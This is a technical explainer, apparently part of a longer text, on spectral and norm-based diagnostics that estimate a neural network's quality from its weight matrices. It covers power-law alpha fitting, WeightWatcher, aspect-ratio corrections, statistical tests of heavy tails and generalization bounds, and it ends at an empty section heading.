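# Judging neural network quality from the weights alone: spectral and norm-based diagnostics

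## Weight matrices, their spectra and what model quality means

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Many people who use a large network did not train it. They receive a pretrained model, meaning the finished weights, and have to decide whether it is good enough to use as is, adapt or compress. They usually decide by running the model on examples it has never seen and counting the mistakes.

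Testing a model takes suitable examples, which the person holding it may not have. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) describes how this happens in industry, where one group gathers data, another trains models, and a third receives a model without the training data, the test data or a record of the training. Even a user with data may lack a good test. For a chatbot, a convenient measure such as perplexity (how well the model predicts the next word) is only a proxy for the judgement of human readers. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers often keep their training sets secret, and that some measures of quality take too much computation on very large training sets.

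Weight-based diagnostics compute a few numbers from each layer's weights without running the model, so a user needs the weights but no example data. Proponents claim that these numbers predict how well a network will do on new data, and that they identify layers in which training went wrong. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Layers, weight matrices and spectra

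The simplest kind of layer turns an input vector x into Wx + b and then applies a fixed non-linear function to each entry. W is the weight matrix, a table of learned numbers, and b is a short list of offsets, which the diagnostics ignore. A layer with 256 inputs and 1,024 outputs has a W with 1,024 rows and 256 columns, or 262,144 weights. That is too many to judge by eye, so the diagnostics summarise the matrix.

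The summary starts from the singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the singular values, and the 1,024 by 256 matrix has 256 of them. The layer amplifies input directions with large singular values and nearly discards those with singular values near zero. Squaring the singular values gives the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the numbers λ for which WᵀWv = λv has a non-zero solution v.

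Two common measures of a weight matrix's size can be computed from its singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix. If W has singular values 3 and 1, those eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the spectral norm is 3 and the Frobenius norm is √10, about 3.16.

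A histogram of the eigenvalues is the layer's eigenvalue spectrum, or empirical spectral density (ESD). It shows the strengths of the stretches but not their directions, which are in U and V. Replacing U and V in a trained layer with random rotations would leave every eigenvalue unchanged but ruin what the layer computes. Any diagnostic built on the spectrum therefore relies on the empirical assumption that, in networks produced by ordinary training, the strengths carry enough information to be useful by themselves.

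### What a random matrix looks like

Training normally begins from random weights, so the natural yardstick for a trained layer is the spectrum of a random matrix. The Marchenko–Pastur law supplies it. Take a matrix W with N rows and M columns, N at least as large as M, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance s². Form X = WᵀW / N, where the division by N stops the eigenvalues from growing merely because the matrix is tall. As N and M grow with the ratio Q = N/M held fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues of X approaches the density

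ρ(λ) = Q √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πs²λ)

between the two edges

λ₋ = s²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = s²(1 + 1/√Q)²,

and the density is zero outside them.

For the 1,024 by 256 matrix with s² = 1, Q is 4 and 1/√Q is 0.5, so the lower edge is 0.5² = 0.25 and the upper edge is 1.5² = 2.25. The eigenvalues average 1 (the average always equals s²), but their histogram peaks near 0.45. If the 256 columns were exactly perpendicular and of equal length, every eigenvalue would be 1. Random columns overlap slightly, and the accumulated overlaps spread the eigenvalues out. The overlaps are smaller in a taller matrix, so with Q = 16 the edges are about 0.56 and 1.56, while for a square matrix they are 0 and 4.

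The upper edge is sharp even for matrices of modest size. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the scale of the largest eigenvalue's chance fluctuations around this edge, which shrinks as M to the power −2/3 and is about 0.02 in this example. A largest eigenvalue of 2.27 would therefore be unremarkable, but one of 3 would be very hard to explain by chance. It would suggest that the weights are no longer independent noise and that many of them line up along some direction to which the layer responds far more strongly than a random layer would.

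Martin and Mahoney found this pattern in one square layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. Before training, the eigenvalues lay between 0 and about 3.2. After training, most still spanned roughly the same range, but several lay clearly above it, the largest at about 7.2. The Frobenius norm had hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at the total size of the weights would have missed the effect.

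An outlying eigenvalue can be misleading. The edges of the bulk depend on the variance s², which the analyst has to estimate for a trained layer. If the true variance in the worked example were 2 instead of 1, the upper edge would be 4.5, and an eigenvalue of 3 would lie inside the bulk. A handful of enormous weights can also push an eigenvalue out of the bulk even if the layer has no broad pattern. Even real structure may not be useful, since a network that has memorised wrongly labelled examples has also departed from randomness.

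### Heavy tails, scale and shape

In the small networks that Martin and Mahoney examined, a few eigenvalues stood apart from a bulk that still looked random. Larger networks, such as the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception, mostly showed no clear boundary between bulk and outliers. Their eigenvalue histograms declined gradually over a wide range, a pattern the literature calls a heavy tail.

The tail is usually described by a power law, in which the density above some minimum eigenvalue is proportional to λ^(−α), with the exponent alpha (α) greater than 1. Doubling the eigenvalue anywhere in the tail cuts the density to a quarter if α is 2 and to a sixteenth if α is 4. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail. The share of the tail lying beyond ten times its starting point is one in ten for α = 2 and one in a thousand for α = 4. With logarithms on both axes, a power law is a straight line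 with slope −α, whereas a bell curve bends down ever more steeply and the Marchenko–Pastur density stops at its edge. A real layer has finitely many eigenvalues, so the line can hold over a limited range at best, and the fitted alpha depends on how the analyst chooses that range. Wilson and colleagues note that trained matrices can have heavy-tailed spectra even though their individual entries are not heavy-tailed.

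Multiplying every weight in a layer by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100, which shifts the histogram to the right on logarithmic axes without changing its shape. This changes the norms but not alpha, so norms are classed as scale metrics and alpha as a shape metric. Weighted alpha, which is alpha times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, combines scale and shape and fits neither category. The field does not use these labels consistently. For example, WeightWatcher, the open-source program most people use to compute these metrics, lists stable rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest) as a scale metric, even though multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change it.

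The distinction matters because the scale of a layer is partly arbitrary. Many networks use a non-linear function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, doubling the weights of the first layer and halving those of the second leaves the output unchanged for every input. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses this to show that a layer's norm can be made arbitrarily large or small without changing the network's behaviour. (The average of the two layers' log norms stays the same, because the changes cancel.) Alpha is also unaffected by this rescaling, but that does not show that it measures anything useful.

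### Three things that "quality" can mean

Papers on these diagnostics speak of quality, generalization and good training almost interchangeably. At least three different targets hide behind the words.

One meaning of "model quality" is performance on unseen data, which for a classifier is usually its test accuracy. The term has this meaning from here on, since prospective users most often want to know how a model will perform on new data. Most surveys of published models also measure quality this way. For example, when Martin and colleagues write that smaller norms imply better generalization, they mean higher test accuracy.

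The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on the training data and its performance on the test data. If network A scores 99 per cent in training and 90 per cent on the test, and network B scores 82 and 80, A is the better model even though its gap is 9 points and B's is only 2. An untrained classifier choosing among ten equally common classes gets about 10 per cent on both, so a score that tracked the gap perfectly would rank this useless network best. A smaller gap reliably indicates better test performance only among models that fit their training data equally well, because their gaps then differ only through their test results. Image classifiers trained to near-zero error come close to this condition. Large language models often do not reach zero training loss, as Wilson and colleagues point out, so the one with the smallest gap may not perform best on the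 test. Older papers may also use the term differently. In 2018, Martin and Mahoney used "Generalization Gap" to mean the observation that networks trained on smaller batches of examples at each step tend to do better on new data.

The quality of a single layer is harder to define, because a layer has no test accuracy of its own. WeightWatcher flags layers as overtrained or undertrained, where undertrained means that the weights still look close to random. Another approach is to reset a trained layer, either to its own starting values or to fresh random ones, and measure the change in the network's performance. Mason-Williams and colleagues, who build on earlier work of this sort, call the layer robust if performance barely suffers and critical if it collapses. Resetting shows whether the network depends on the layer, but a layer that learned almost nothing may do no harm if the other layers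 compensate.

Martin and colleagues report a case in which the layer diagnosis and the accuracy disagree. They compared a small image classifier, ResNet20, with a compressed version of it. The original was slightly more accurate, at 91.45 per cent against 91.02, but it had two layers with alpha far above 6, the range that they associate with undertraining, and the compressed version had none. The diagnosis may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the two layers contributed little to the model's output. The accuracies cannot settle which, so a test of layer diagnosis needs an independent way of knowing which layers are bad.

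### How to read a rank correlation

Most of the evidence about whole models comes from computing a score for each of several networks and checking whether the scores put the networks in the same order as their test accuracies do. A rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

Kendall's tau compares models in pairs. Four models make six pairs, so if the score and the accuracy agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the difference between each model's two ranks, and penalises one large misplacement more than several small ones. In the same example, where two neighbouring models are swapped, rho is 0.8. The two measures usually lead to similar conclusions, but a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.67 are not the same degree of agreement. Since a lower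 alpha is supposed to go with a better model, a value near −1 counts as success when alpha is compared with accuracy, and a value near +1 when it is compared with error.

Rank correlations don't measure how far apart the models are, so tau can be perfect even when the differences in accuracy are too small to matter to any user. Small samples are a worse problem. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so a score unrelated to quality will produce the right one about once in 24 tries. A researcher who tries several scores on several small families of models should therefore expect some high correlations by luck.

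### Origin of the approach

Charles Martin, a machine-learning consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the approach in a 2018 paper that applied random matrix theory to published networks and to small ones they trained themselves. They proposed heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR), the theory that good training by itself gives layer spectra heavy tails. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) then used the observation to rank pretrained models, and the pair later worked with Serena Peng on the survey of hundreds of public models cited above. Martin began WeightWatcher in the same period. His firm, Calculation Consulting, hosts the code in its public repository and had counted more than 115,000 downloads by the time of its workshop slides, *Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*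 (2023). The tool is free, but its page also advertises the consulting practice, and Martin is an author of much of the evidence in its favour. This is common with research software and is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes independent tests more valuable than their number alone would suggest.

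## How the scores are computed from a weight matrix

WeightWatcher computes alpha for each layer separately and then averages over the network. A fully connected layer's weights already form a matrix, W, so they need no preparation. The program obtains the eigenvalue spectrum from the singular values of W. It then fits a curve to the spectrum, and several choices in the fitting can change alpha.

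### Fitting alpha to one layer

The fit needs a starting point for the tail, x_min, and ignores every eigenvalue below it. Martin and colleagues find x_min by a search. For each candidate value, the program keeps the n eigenvalues at or above it and estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the α under which those eigenvalues would have been most probable. For a power law with no upper limit the answer has a closed form,

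α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/x_min),

where the sum runs over the n tail eigenvalues. The program then checks the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. This is the largest gap between two cumulative curves, one for the actual share of tail eigenvalues below each value and one for the share that the fitted power law predicts. The program keeps the x_min with the smallest KS distance, along with its alpha.

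Suppose that x_min is 1 and the tail consists of the eigenvalues 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. Their natural logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, which add up to 4.17, so α is 1 + 5/4.17, or about 2.20. The KS distance is about 0.20, because the fitted law puts 20 per cent of the tail below 1.2, where there are no eigenvalues. If x_min were 2, only the eigenvalues 2, 3 and 6 would remain, α would be 2.99 and the KS distance would be 0.33. The search would therefore select an x_min of 1, which gives the smaller KS distance.

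The Hill estimator, common in work that uses alpha to guide training, has the same formula but skips the search for x_min. The analyst fixes a number k, takes the k largest eigenvalues as the tail and uses the next largest as x_min. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, prefer it, saying it has proved more reliable in such applications. The two methods can place x_min very differently in the same layer, so their alphas are not interchangeable. Mason-Williams and colleagues print the formula without the leading 1, which would give 1.20 in the example, the exponent of the cumulative distribution rather than the density. They took their measurements with WeightWatcher, so the error should not affect their results.

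### The other scores, and averaging over layers

Several of the other scores need no fit. The table compares them for the layer in the example, with three more eigenvalues added below the tail (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). The last column shows the scores after multiplying every weight by 10, which multiplies every eigenvalue and x_min by 100. Logarithms are to base 10.

| Score | Formula for one layer | Example layer | Weights × 10 |
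|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/x_min), tail only | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Log spectral norm | log λ_max | 0.78 | 2.78 |
| Log Frobenius norm | log Σλᵢ | 1.18 | 3.18 |
| Weighted alpha | α log λ_max | 1.71 | 6.11 |
| Log alpha-norm | log Σλᵢ^α | 1.86 | 6.25 |
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ_max | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Marchenko–Pastur soft rank | λ₊ / λ_max | needs a fitted bulk | unchanged |

By convention, the two log norms are logarithms of the squared norms, which only doubles their values. The alpha-norm, or α-Schatten norm, raises each eigenvalue to the power of the layer's alpha and sums the results. Its largest term is λ_max^α, and the logarithm of that term is weighted alpha. The logarithm of the alpha-norm is therefore close to weighted alpha when the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum, as it does here, contributing 51 of the total of 72.

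Stable rank is a rough count of the directions that share a layer's strength. It is 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero and equals the number of eigenvalues if all are the same size. A random 1,024 by 256 matrix has a stable rank of about 114. Marchenko–Pastur soft rank is the upper edge of the random bulk, λ₊, divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is close to 1 for a random layer and falls as the largest eigenvalue moves further above the bulk. In the CIFAR-10 layer described earlier, it would be about 3.2/7.2, or 0.44. Any uncertainty in λ₊ carries over to the soft rank.

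Weighted alpha behaves awkwardly when the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is below 1. Its logarithm is then negative, so a larger alpha lowers the score, which is supposed to mean better quality. With λ_max = 0.5, an alpha of 2 gives −0.6 and an alpha of 6 gives −1.8. Whether a layer's λ_max is below 1 depends partly on convention. Dividing WᵀW by the number of rows, as is usual in random matrix theory, lowers the log spectral norm of a layer with 1,024 rows by about 3. Martin and colleagues avoid this shift by not rescaling the weights.

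To score a whole network, researchers take the plain average of the layer scores. If they summed the scores instead, a twenty-layer network would score twice as high as a ten-layer network built from identical layers. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, print weighted alpha as a sum in the main text and as an average in the appendix, where they explain that a sum would trivially depend on depth. Mason-Williams and colleagues print weighted alpha without the logarithm, as α times λ_max. Values from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same formula and the same logarithm base.

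### Choices that move the result

The search for x_min works best when the KS distance has one clear minimum. Martin and Mahoney found one in the third fully connected layer of the image classifier VGG16, which they consider a nearly ideal case. They found no clear minimum in two layers from weaker networks. One looked more like a random bulk with a few outliers. In the other, the tail ended early, and a wide range of starting points gave similarly poor fits. A small change in such a layer can move x_min a long way, which also changes alpha. Martin and Mahoney call power-law fitting "very finicky" and advise users to look at plots of the spectrum as well as the program's output.

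Alpha also depends on whether the fitted law has an upper limit. Martin and colleagues describe the law as truncated, running from x_min to the largest eigenvalue, but the closed formula has no upper limit. Including the limit in the likelihood lowers alpha, because slowly decaying laws are no longer penalized for placing probability beyond the largest eigenvalue. In the five-point example, alpha falls from 2.20 to about 1.23. The difference shrinks as the tail gains eigenvalues, so it matters mainly for small layers.

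Alpha is also noisy when the tail contains few eigenvalues. If the tail eigenvalues were independent draws from a true power law, the standard error of alpha would be about (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. Eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains two practical warnings. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, whose 2009 procedure underlies the fits, give a rule of thumb that a reliable estimate needs at least 50 tail points. Martin and colleagues write that the method works very well for alpha between 2 and 4 but is imprecise outside that range, especially above it. With 50 points, the formula gives an error of 0.28 at α = 3 and 0.71 at α = 6, so alpha is less precise around 6, the threshold for calling a layer undertrained, than in the range where most healthy layers are supposed to lie.

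Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the random start. In the five layers with 512 eigenvalues each, the standard error of the mean alpha was at most 0.04. In the output layer, which has only ten eigenvalues, it was 0.8. With 100 networks, that implies a standard deviation of about 8 between networks, although their test accuracies varied by only about half a percentage point, so a single estimate of alpha from such a small layer is useless. In a later experiment, they compared alpha before and after training in networks with artificial starting spectra. Many of the fits used fewer than 50 points. When they repeated the estimates with at least 50 points in every layer except the output layer, the patchy relation between alpha before and after training became clear.

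Convolutional layers, the main component of most image classifiers, raise a more basic problem because their weights do not form a matrix. Such a layer slides a small filter across the image, and its weights fill a four-dimensional table indexed by filter row, filter column, input channel and output channel. Take a layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels. Martin and colleagues list three treatments:

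- Cut the table into nine matrices of 128 by 64, one for each filter position, and analyse each separately.
- Stack the nine slices into one matrix of 1,152 by 64.
- Apply a Fourier transform to the filters and take the singular values of the resulting coefficients.

They consider the Fourier method mathematically sound but slow, and the stacked version ambiguous. Since they had thousands of layers to process, they chose the slices, which are the fastest to analyse and the easiest to reproduce. They also multiply each slice by k/√2, where k is the filter width, to match the scale of a fully connected layer. For a 3 by 3 filter, this adds about 0.65 to the log spectral norm and does not change alpha. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, arrange the weights differently, which would turn the same layer into a 128 by 576 matrix.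 They concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, but report that similar methods gave the same qualitative results.

The last set of choices determines which layers enter the average. Martin and Mahoney leave out any layer with an alpha of 8 or more, reasoning that the power law fits it badly or that its weights are still close to random. But layers with near-random weights are the ones a search for undertraining should find. If a network has four layers at alpha 3 and one at 7.9, for example, its average is 3.98. If the fifth layer worsens to 8.1, the rule drops it and the average improves to 3. The individual alphas are therefore a better guide to bad layers than the average.

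Embedding layers, which turn a language model's input words into lists of numbers, need separate treatment. In GPT, an early OpenAI language model, Martin and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was roughly 10 to 100 in most layers but around 100,000 in the first embedding layer. They left the embedding layers out of their averages for the GPT models because the differences in scale would have distorted the norms.

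### The effect of a matrix's shape

The way a convolutional layer is cut into matrices can affect its alpha. In the example above, the ratio of the longer side to the shorter is 2 for the slices, 18 for the stacked matrix and 4.5 for the version of Thamm and colleagues. If the weights were purely random, the Marchenko–Pastur law would give a largest eigenvalue about 34 times the smallest for the slices, but only 2.6 times for the stacked matrix. A spectrum with a narrow range drops off steeply, which produces a large alpha. The stacked matrix could therefore look less well trained than the slices even though both contain the same weights.

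Hu and colleagues call this the aspect-ratio bias. It affects ordinary matrices too, since layers in the same network often differ in shape. When ResNet18, an image classifier, is trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, its final layer has a 512 by 100 matrix. With random weights of unit variance, that matrix's eigenvalues would lie between about 0.31 and 2.08, while a square layer's would lie between 0 and 4. Training has to stretch the long, thin layer's spectrum further before alpha falls to the same value. A user who applies one threshold to both layers may therefore call the thin one undertrained because of its shape.

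Their correction, Fixed-Aspect-Ratio Matrix Subsampling (FARMS), measures every layer through windows of the same shape. They slide a window, usually square, across the matrix to obtain several overlapping submatrices, compute the eigenvalues of each, and fit a single alpha to the pooled eigenvalues. Pooling is equivalent to averaging the submatrices' spectra because each submatrix has the same number of eigenvalues. For a convolutional layer, they pool eigenvalues across the filter positions, fit an alpha for each window location, and average the alphas.

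Hu and colleagues tested FARMS by adding it to methods that already relied on alpha. One of them, AlphaPruning, deletes more weights from the layers of a language model where alpha is higher. The researchers combined it with three rules for choosing the individual weights and removed between 70 and 85 per cent of the weights from two sizes of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. FARMS lowered perplexity in all 24 comparisons. For LLaMA-7B with 80 per cent of its weights removed by a rule called SparseGPT, perplexity fell from 96.0 to 79.4. At 70 per cent, it fell only from 18.66 to 18.53, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. Average accuracy on seven language tasks rose in 22 of 24 comparisons, by at most 1.7 percentage points, and fell in the other two.

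The results for training image classifiers are more direct evidence about the effect of matrix shape. TempBalance, a method that gives layers with high alphas a larger learning rate, normally exempts the first and last layers and others with few eigenvalues. When Hu and colleagues removed the exemption, the accuracy of VGG19 on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.19 to 73.22 per cent. When they also used FARMS, accuracy held steady or improved after the exemption was removed, as one would expect if FARMS corrected the estimates for oddly shaped layers. The overall gains were modest. Across four classifiers, FARMS raised average accuracy by 0.14 to 0.32 points over TempBalance with its exemption.

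These experiments show that alpha works better as a control signal after the correction, but they do not directly test whether the corrected alpha identifies undertrained layers. Hu and colleagues also report that networks trained with FARMS mostly have lower and more even alphas, and present this as a sign of good training. That argument is circular because it relies on the assumption that alpha measures training quality.

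FARMS adds settings of its own, including the window size. When Hu and colleagues varied the window on LLaMA-7B, whose matrices are at least 4,096 wide, submatrices of 2,000 by 2,000 lowered perplexity from 96 without the correction to between 79 and 87. Windows of 500 by 500 gave perplexities between 88 and 99, hardly an improvement. One likely reason is that a small window weakens what the layer has learned relative to the noise. Halving both sides of a square matrix halves the singular value of a pattern spread evenly across it, but reduces the largest singular value of the random part only by a factor of √2. The window must be small enough to fit every layer but large enough to preserve the learned structure, which may be impossible in networks with some very narrow layers.

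### Are the tails power laws?

The fitting procedure returns an alpha for any list of positive numbers, so getting one does not show that the tail follows a power law. After examining nearly 10,000 weight matrices, Martin and colleagues reported that they could fit a truncated power law to almost all of them, with alpha between 2 and 4 in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. A fit is weaker evidence for a power law than passing a test that compares it with chance or with other curves.

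Martin and Mahoney quote the physicist Didier Sornette's rule of thumb that a power law becomes meaningful when it holds over at least two or three factors of ten on both axes. Few layers could meet this standard. In a power law with α = 3, only one tail eigenvalue in 10,000 exceeds 100 times x_min. Each matrix in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 eigenvalues, and only some of them are in the tail. A typical layer's tail is too short for anyone to tell by eye whether it follows a power law or a curve that bends gently downwards.

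Thamm and colleagues made an early statistical test of whether the tail follows a power law. They first plotted its local slope on logarithmic axes, which would be constant for a power law, and found that it varied in most of their layers. In the last layer of VGG19, the slope was constant over a range of moderate eigenvalues, corresponding to an alpha of about 2, but steepened to about 3 for the largest eigenvalues, so no single exponent describes that tail.

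They then applied the procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman to eight layers from four networks. This procedure generates artificial samples from the fitted power law (2,500 in this case), fits a new power law to each, and counts how many match their own fitted curve at least as badly as the real eigenvalues match theirs. If fewer than 5 per cent do, the analyst rejects the power law. Five of the eight layers failed, each with a proportion below 0.2 per cent. The last layer of VGG19 passed at 5.9 per cent, but a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted it significantly better. Only two layers passed both checks, one in a small convolutional network and the last layer of AlexNet.

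Sample size probably explains part of this pattern. Four of the five clear failures were layers with 4,096 eigenvalues, enough to expose a slight departure from a power law, while the last layers of AlexNet and VGG19 have 1,000. All eight alphas, including those of the layers that failed, lay between 2.07 and 3.02, well inside the range that HT-SR associates with good training. VGG19's second fully connected layer, for example, had an alpha of 2.19 and decisively failed the test. Thamm and colleagues accept that the tails are heavy but reject the idea that one power law generally describes them. They call the exponent a "heuristic tool" for characterising spectra. Their preference for a cut-off in VGG19 fits the earlier work of Martin and Mahoney, who also described truncated tails. However, the two groups do not always mean the same thing by truncation, which can be a sharp upper limit at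 the largest eigenvalue or a gradual exponential decline.

Mason-Williams and colleagues examined the same question in larger models. They compared the power law with four alternatives: an exponential, a log-normal (a bell curve in the logarithm of the eigenvalue), a power law with an exponential cut-off, and a stretched exponential, which can decline more slowly than an ordinary one. For each comparison they used a likelihood ratio, which shows which of two curves makes the observed eigenvalues more probable, and they called the result inconclusive if its p-value exceeded 0.05. The table gives their combined results for 345 layers in two image classifiers (ResNet34 and a vision transformer) and three language models (GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B). For ResNet34 and the power law with a cut-off, the table uses 14 layers instead of the printed 17, because only 14 matches the printed percentage.

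| Alternative curve | Power law fits better | Alternative fits better | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Power law with cut-off | 0 | 50 | 295 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |

The zero in the cut-off row is uninformative, because a pure power law is the special case of the cut-off law with no cut-off and so can never fit better. The comparison with the exponential is more informative, because an exponential tail is not heavy. In 302 of 345 layers (88 per cent), the eigenvalues were not enough to determine even whether the tail was closer to a power law or to an exponential. In the other 43 layers, the power law was the better fit more often. This gives some support to the claim that the tails are heavy, but very little to the claim that they are power laws.

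An inconclusive result is weak evidence against the power law, since a short tail may be compatible with several curves. To get more data from their small MNIST networks, Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled each layer's eigenvalues from 100 trained copies, which gave 51,200 values for each of the first five layers and 1,000 for the last. The log-normal, the cut-off law and the stretched exponential all fit better than the power law in every layer, with p-values of 0.002 or less. The power law fit better than the exponential in the first five layers and worse in the last. However, if each network followed a power law with a slightly different exponent or starting point, the pooled values would not follow one, and with 51,200 points a small discrepancy is enough for rejection. The result is therefore strong evidence against a single power law for the pooled data, but weaker evidence against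 one in each network.

### Using alpha without the power law

The tests give little support to the claim that the tail of a trained layer's spectrum follows a power law as a general rule. Martin and Mahoney rely mainly on a different claim, that alpha is a useful summary of the tail whatever its true shape. They write that the precise form of the tail is "less relevant" for their purposes. Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that the poor fits undermine the statistical basis of alpha and of every score derived from it. This objection is right if alpha is meant to be the exponent of a real power law, but it doesn't apply if alpha is used only as a summary.

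In the formula, alpha depends on the data only through the average of ln(λ/x_min). This average determines the factor by which the geometric mean of the tail eigenvalues exceeds x_min, the start of the tail. The factor is 2.72 when alpha is 2, 1.40 when alpha is 4, and 1.22 when alpha is 6. The undertraining threshold of 6 therefore requires the geometric mean to be at least 22 per cent above x_min. This average can be computed for a tail of any shape, and it could in principle track something useful about training.

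However, alpha is independent of x_min, apart from sampling error, only if the tail follows a power law. For an exponential tail whose density falls by a factor of e over each unit of length, starting the fit at one unit gives an alpha of about 2.7, and starting it at three units gives about 4.8. Two layers with the same tail could therefore receive quite different scores because their fits started at different points. Both values also lie between 2 and 6, so an alpha in the recommended range does not establish that a tail is heavy. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 untrained random matrices of 512 by 512, and a small share of these also had alphas in that range.

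Martin and Mahoney also score the quality of the fit by averaging the KS distance over layers. Martin and colleagues expect poorly trained models to lack good power-law behaviour in many layers, so a bad fit might be a symptom of bad training. The results of Thamm and colleagues are a reason not to read a failed test this way, since most of their failures came from AlexNet and VGG19, which were successful image classifiers. The KS distance is more informative than a pass or fail in one respect, because it measures the size of the misfit, whereas the test result also depends on the number of eigenvalues. A large layer may fail the test because of a discrepancy too small to matter, while a small layer with a much worse fit passes.

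## Theory: why norms and heavy tails might track generalization

Two theories suggest that a layer's weights can help predict performance on new data. Proofs in statistical learning theory show that networks with small weight matrices have a limited generalization gap. Heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR) starts from the spectra that Martin and Mahoney observed in trained networks and uses ideas from physics to explain them. The two theories lead to different scores and can give conflicting answers about whether a large top eigenvalue is a good sign.

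### Norm-based bounds

A layer with spectral norm s multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most s, and a ReLU never increases it. In a three-layer ReLU network with spectral norms 2, 3 and 1.5, an input change of length 0.1 can therefore change the output by at most 2 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.9. The product of the norms, here 9, is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it magnifies any change in its input.

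A small product restricts what the network can memorise. The network can confidently label two similar images differently only if its output changes sharply between them, and a small product limits that change. The network therefore cannot fit most random labellings of its training set, so if it fits the real labels, it has probably found a pattern.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a bound for ReLU networks. They measured capacity, the ability of a family of networks to fit random labels, and showed that it grows at most in proportion to the product of the layers' norms. With the Frobenius norm, the bound does not depend on the number of neurons per layer, so a very wide network can have a small capacity if its weights are small. The bound does include a factor of 2 for every layer after the first, or about 524,000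 in total for a twenty-layer network. They also proved that limiting the combined size of all the weights cannot avoid an exponential dependence on depth.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, obtained a bound without that explicit factor. In outline, with high probability over the choice of n training examples,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C · B · R / (γ√n),

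plus a small term that depends on how high the probability has to be. The margin of an example is the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the highest output for any other class, and γ is any positive threshold. B is the typical length of an input, and C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. R, the spectral complexity, is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction that is larger when a layer spreads its weight over many rows.

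The product of the layers' norms limits how fast the output can change, and the margin is how far the output must change before a right answer becomes wrong, so the bound depends on their ratio. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies both by 10, which leaves the ratio and every prediction unchanged. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) concludes more generally that a norm is meaningful only relative to the scale of the output, and counting errors ignores that scale. Margins alone are also uninformative, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains, because rescaling the weights can enlarge them.

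Margins require data, so a diagnostic based only on weights cannot use them. The main part of the bound that needs no data is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Apart from a factor of 2, the average log spectral norm is the logarithm of this product, divided by the number of layers.

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones, and tracked the product of spectral norms through training. The product correlated closely with the gap between test and training error, but the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. However, the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, and only dividing it by the margins removed this growth. On a measure based on spectral norms alone, without the margins, the network would have scored steadily worse late in training even though the gap had stopped changing.

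Even a correct upper bound can put models in the wrong order. If model A has an error of 5 per cent and a bound of 60 per cent, while model B has an error of 8 per cent and a bound of 40 per cent, both bounds hold, but the better model has the higher bound. Bounds that multiply the layers' spectral norms are loose partly because they ignore how the layers align. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 3. The product of their spectral norms is 9, yet together they shrink every input to 0.3 times its size. If both layers instead multiplied the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, together they would stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 9, but each layer would have the same spectrum as before, so no score computed from the separate spectra can distinguish the two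 networks.

The complexity term also limits the gap between training and test error, not the test error itself, so even a perfectly tight bound would not necessarily rank models by quality.

### The phases of heavy-tailed self-regularization

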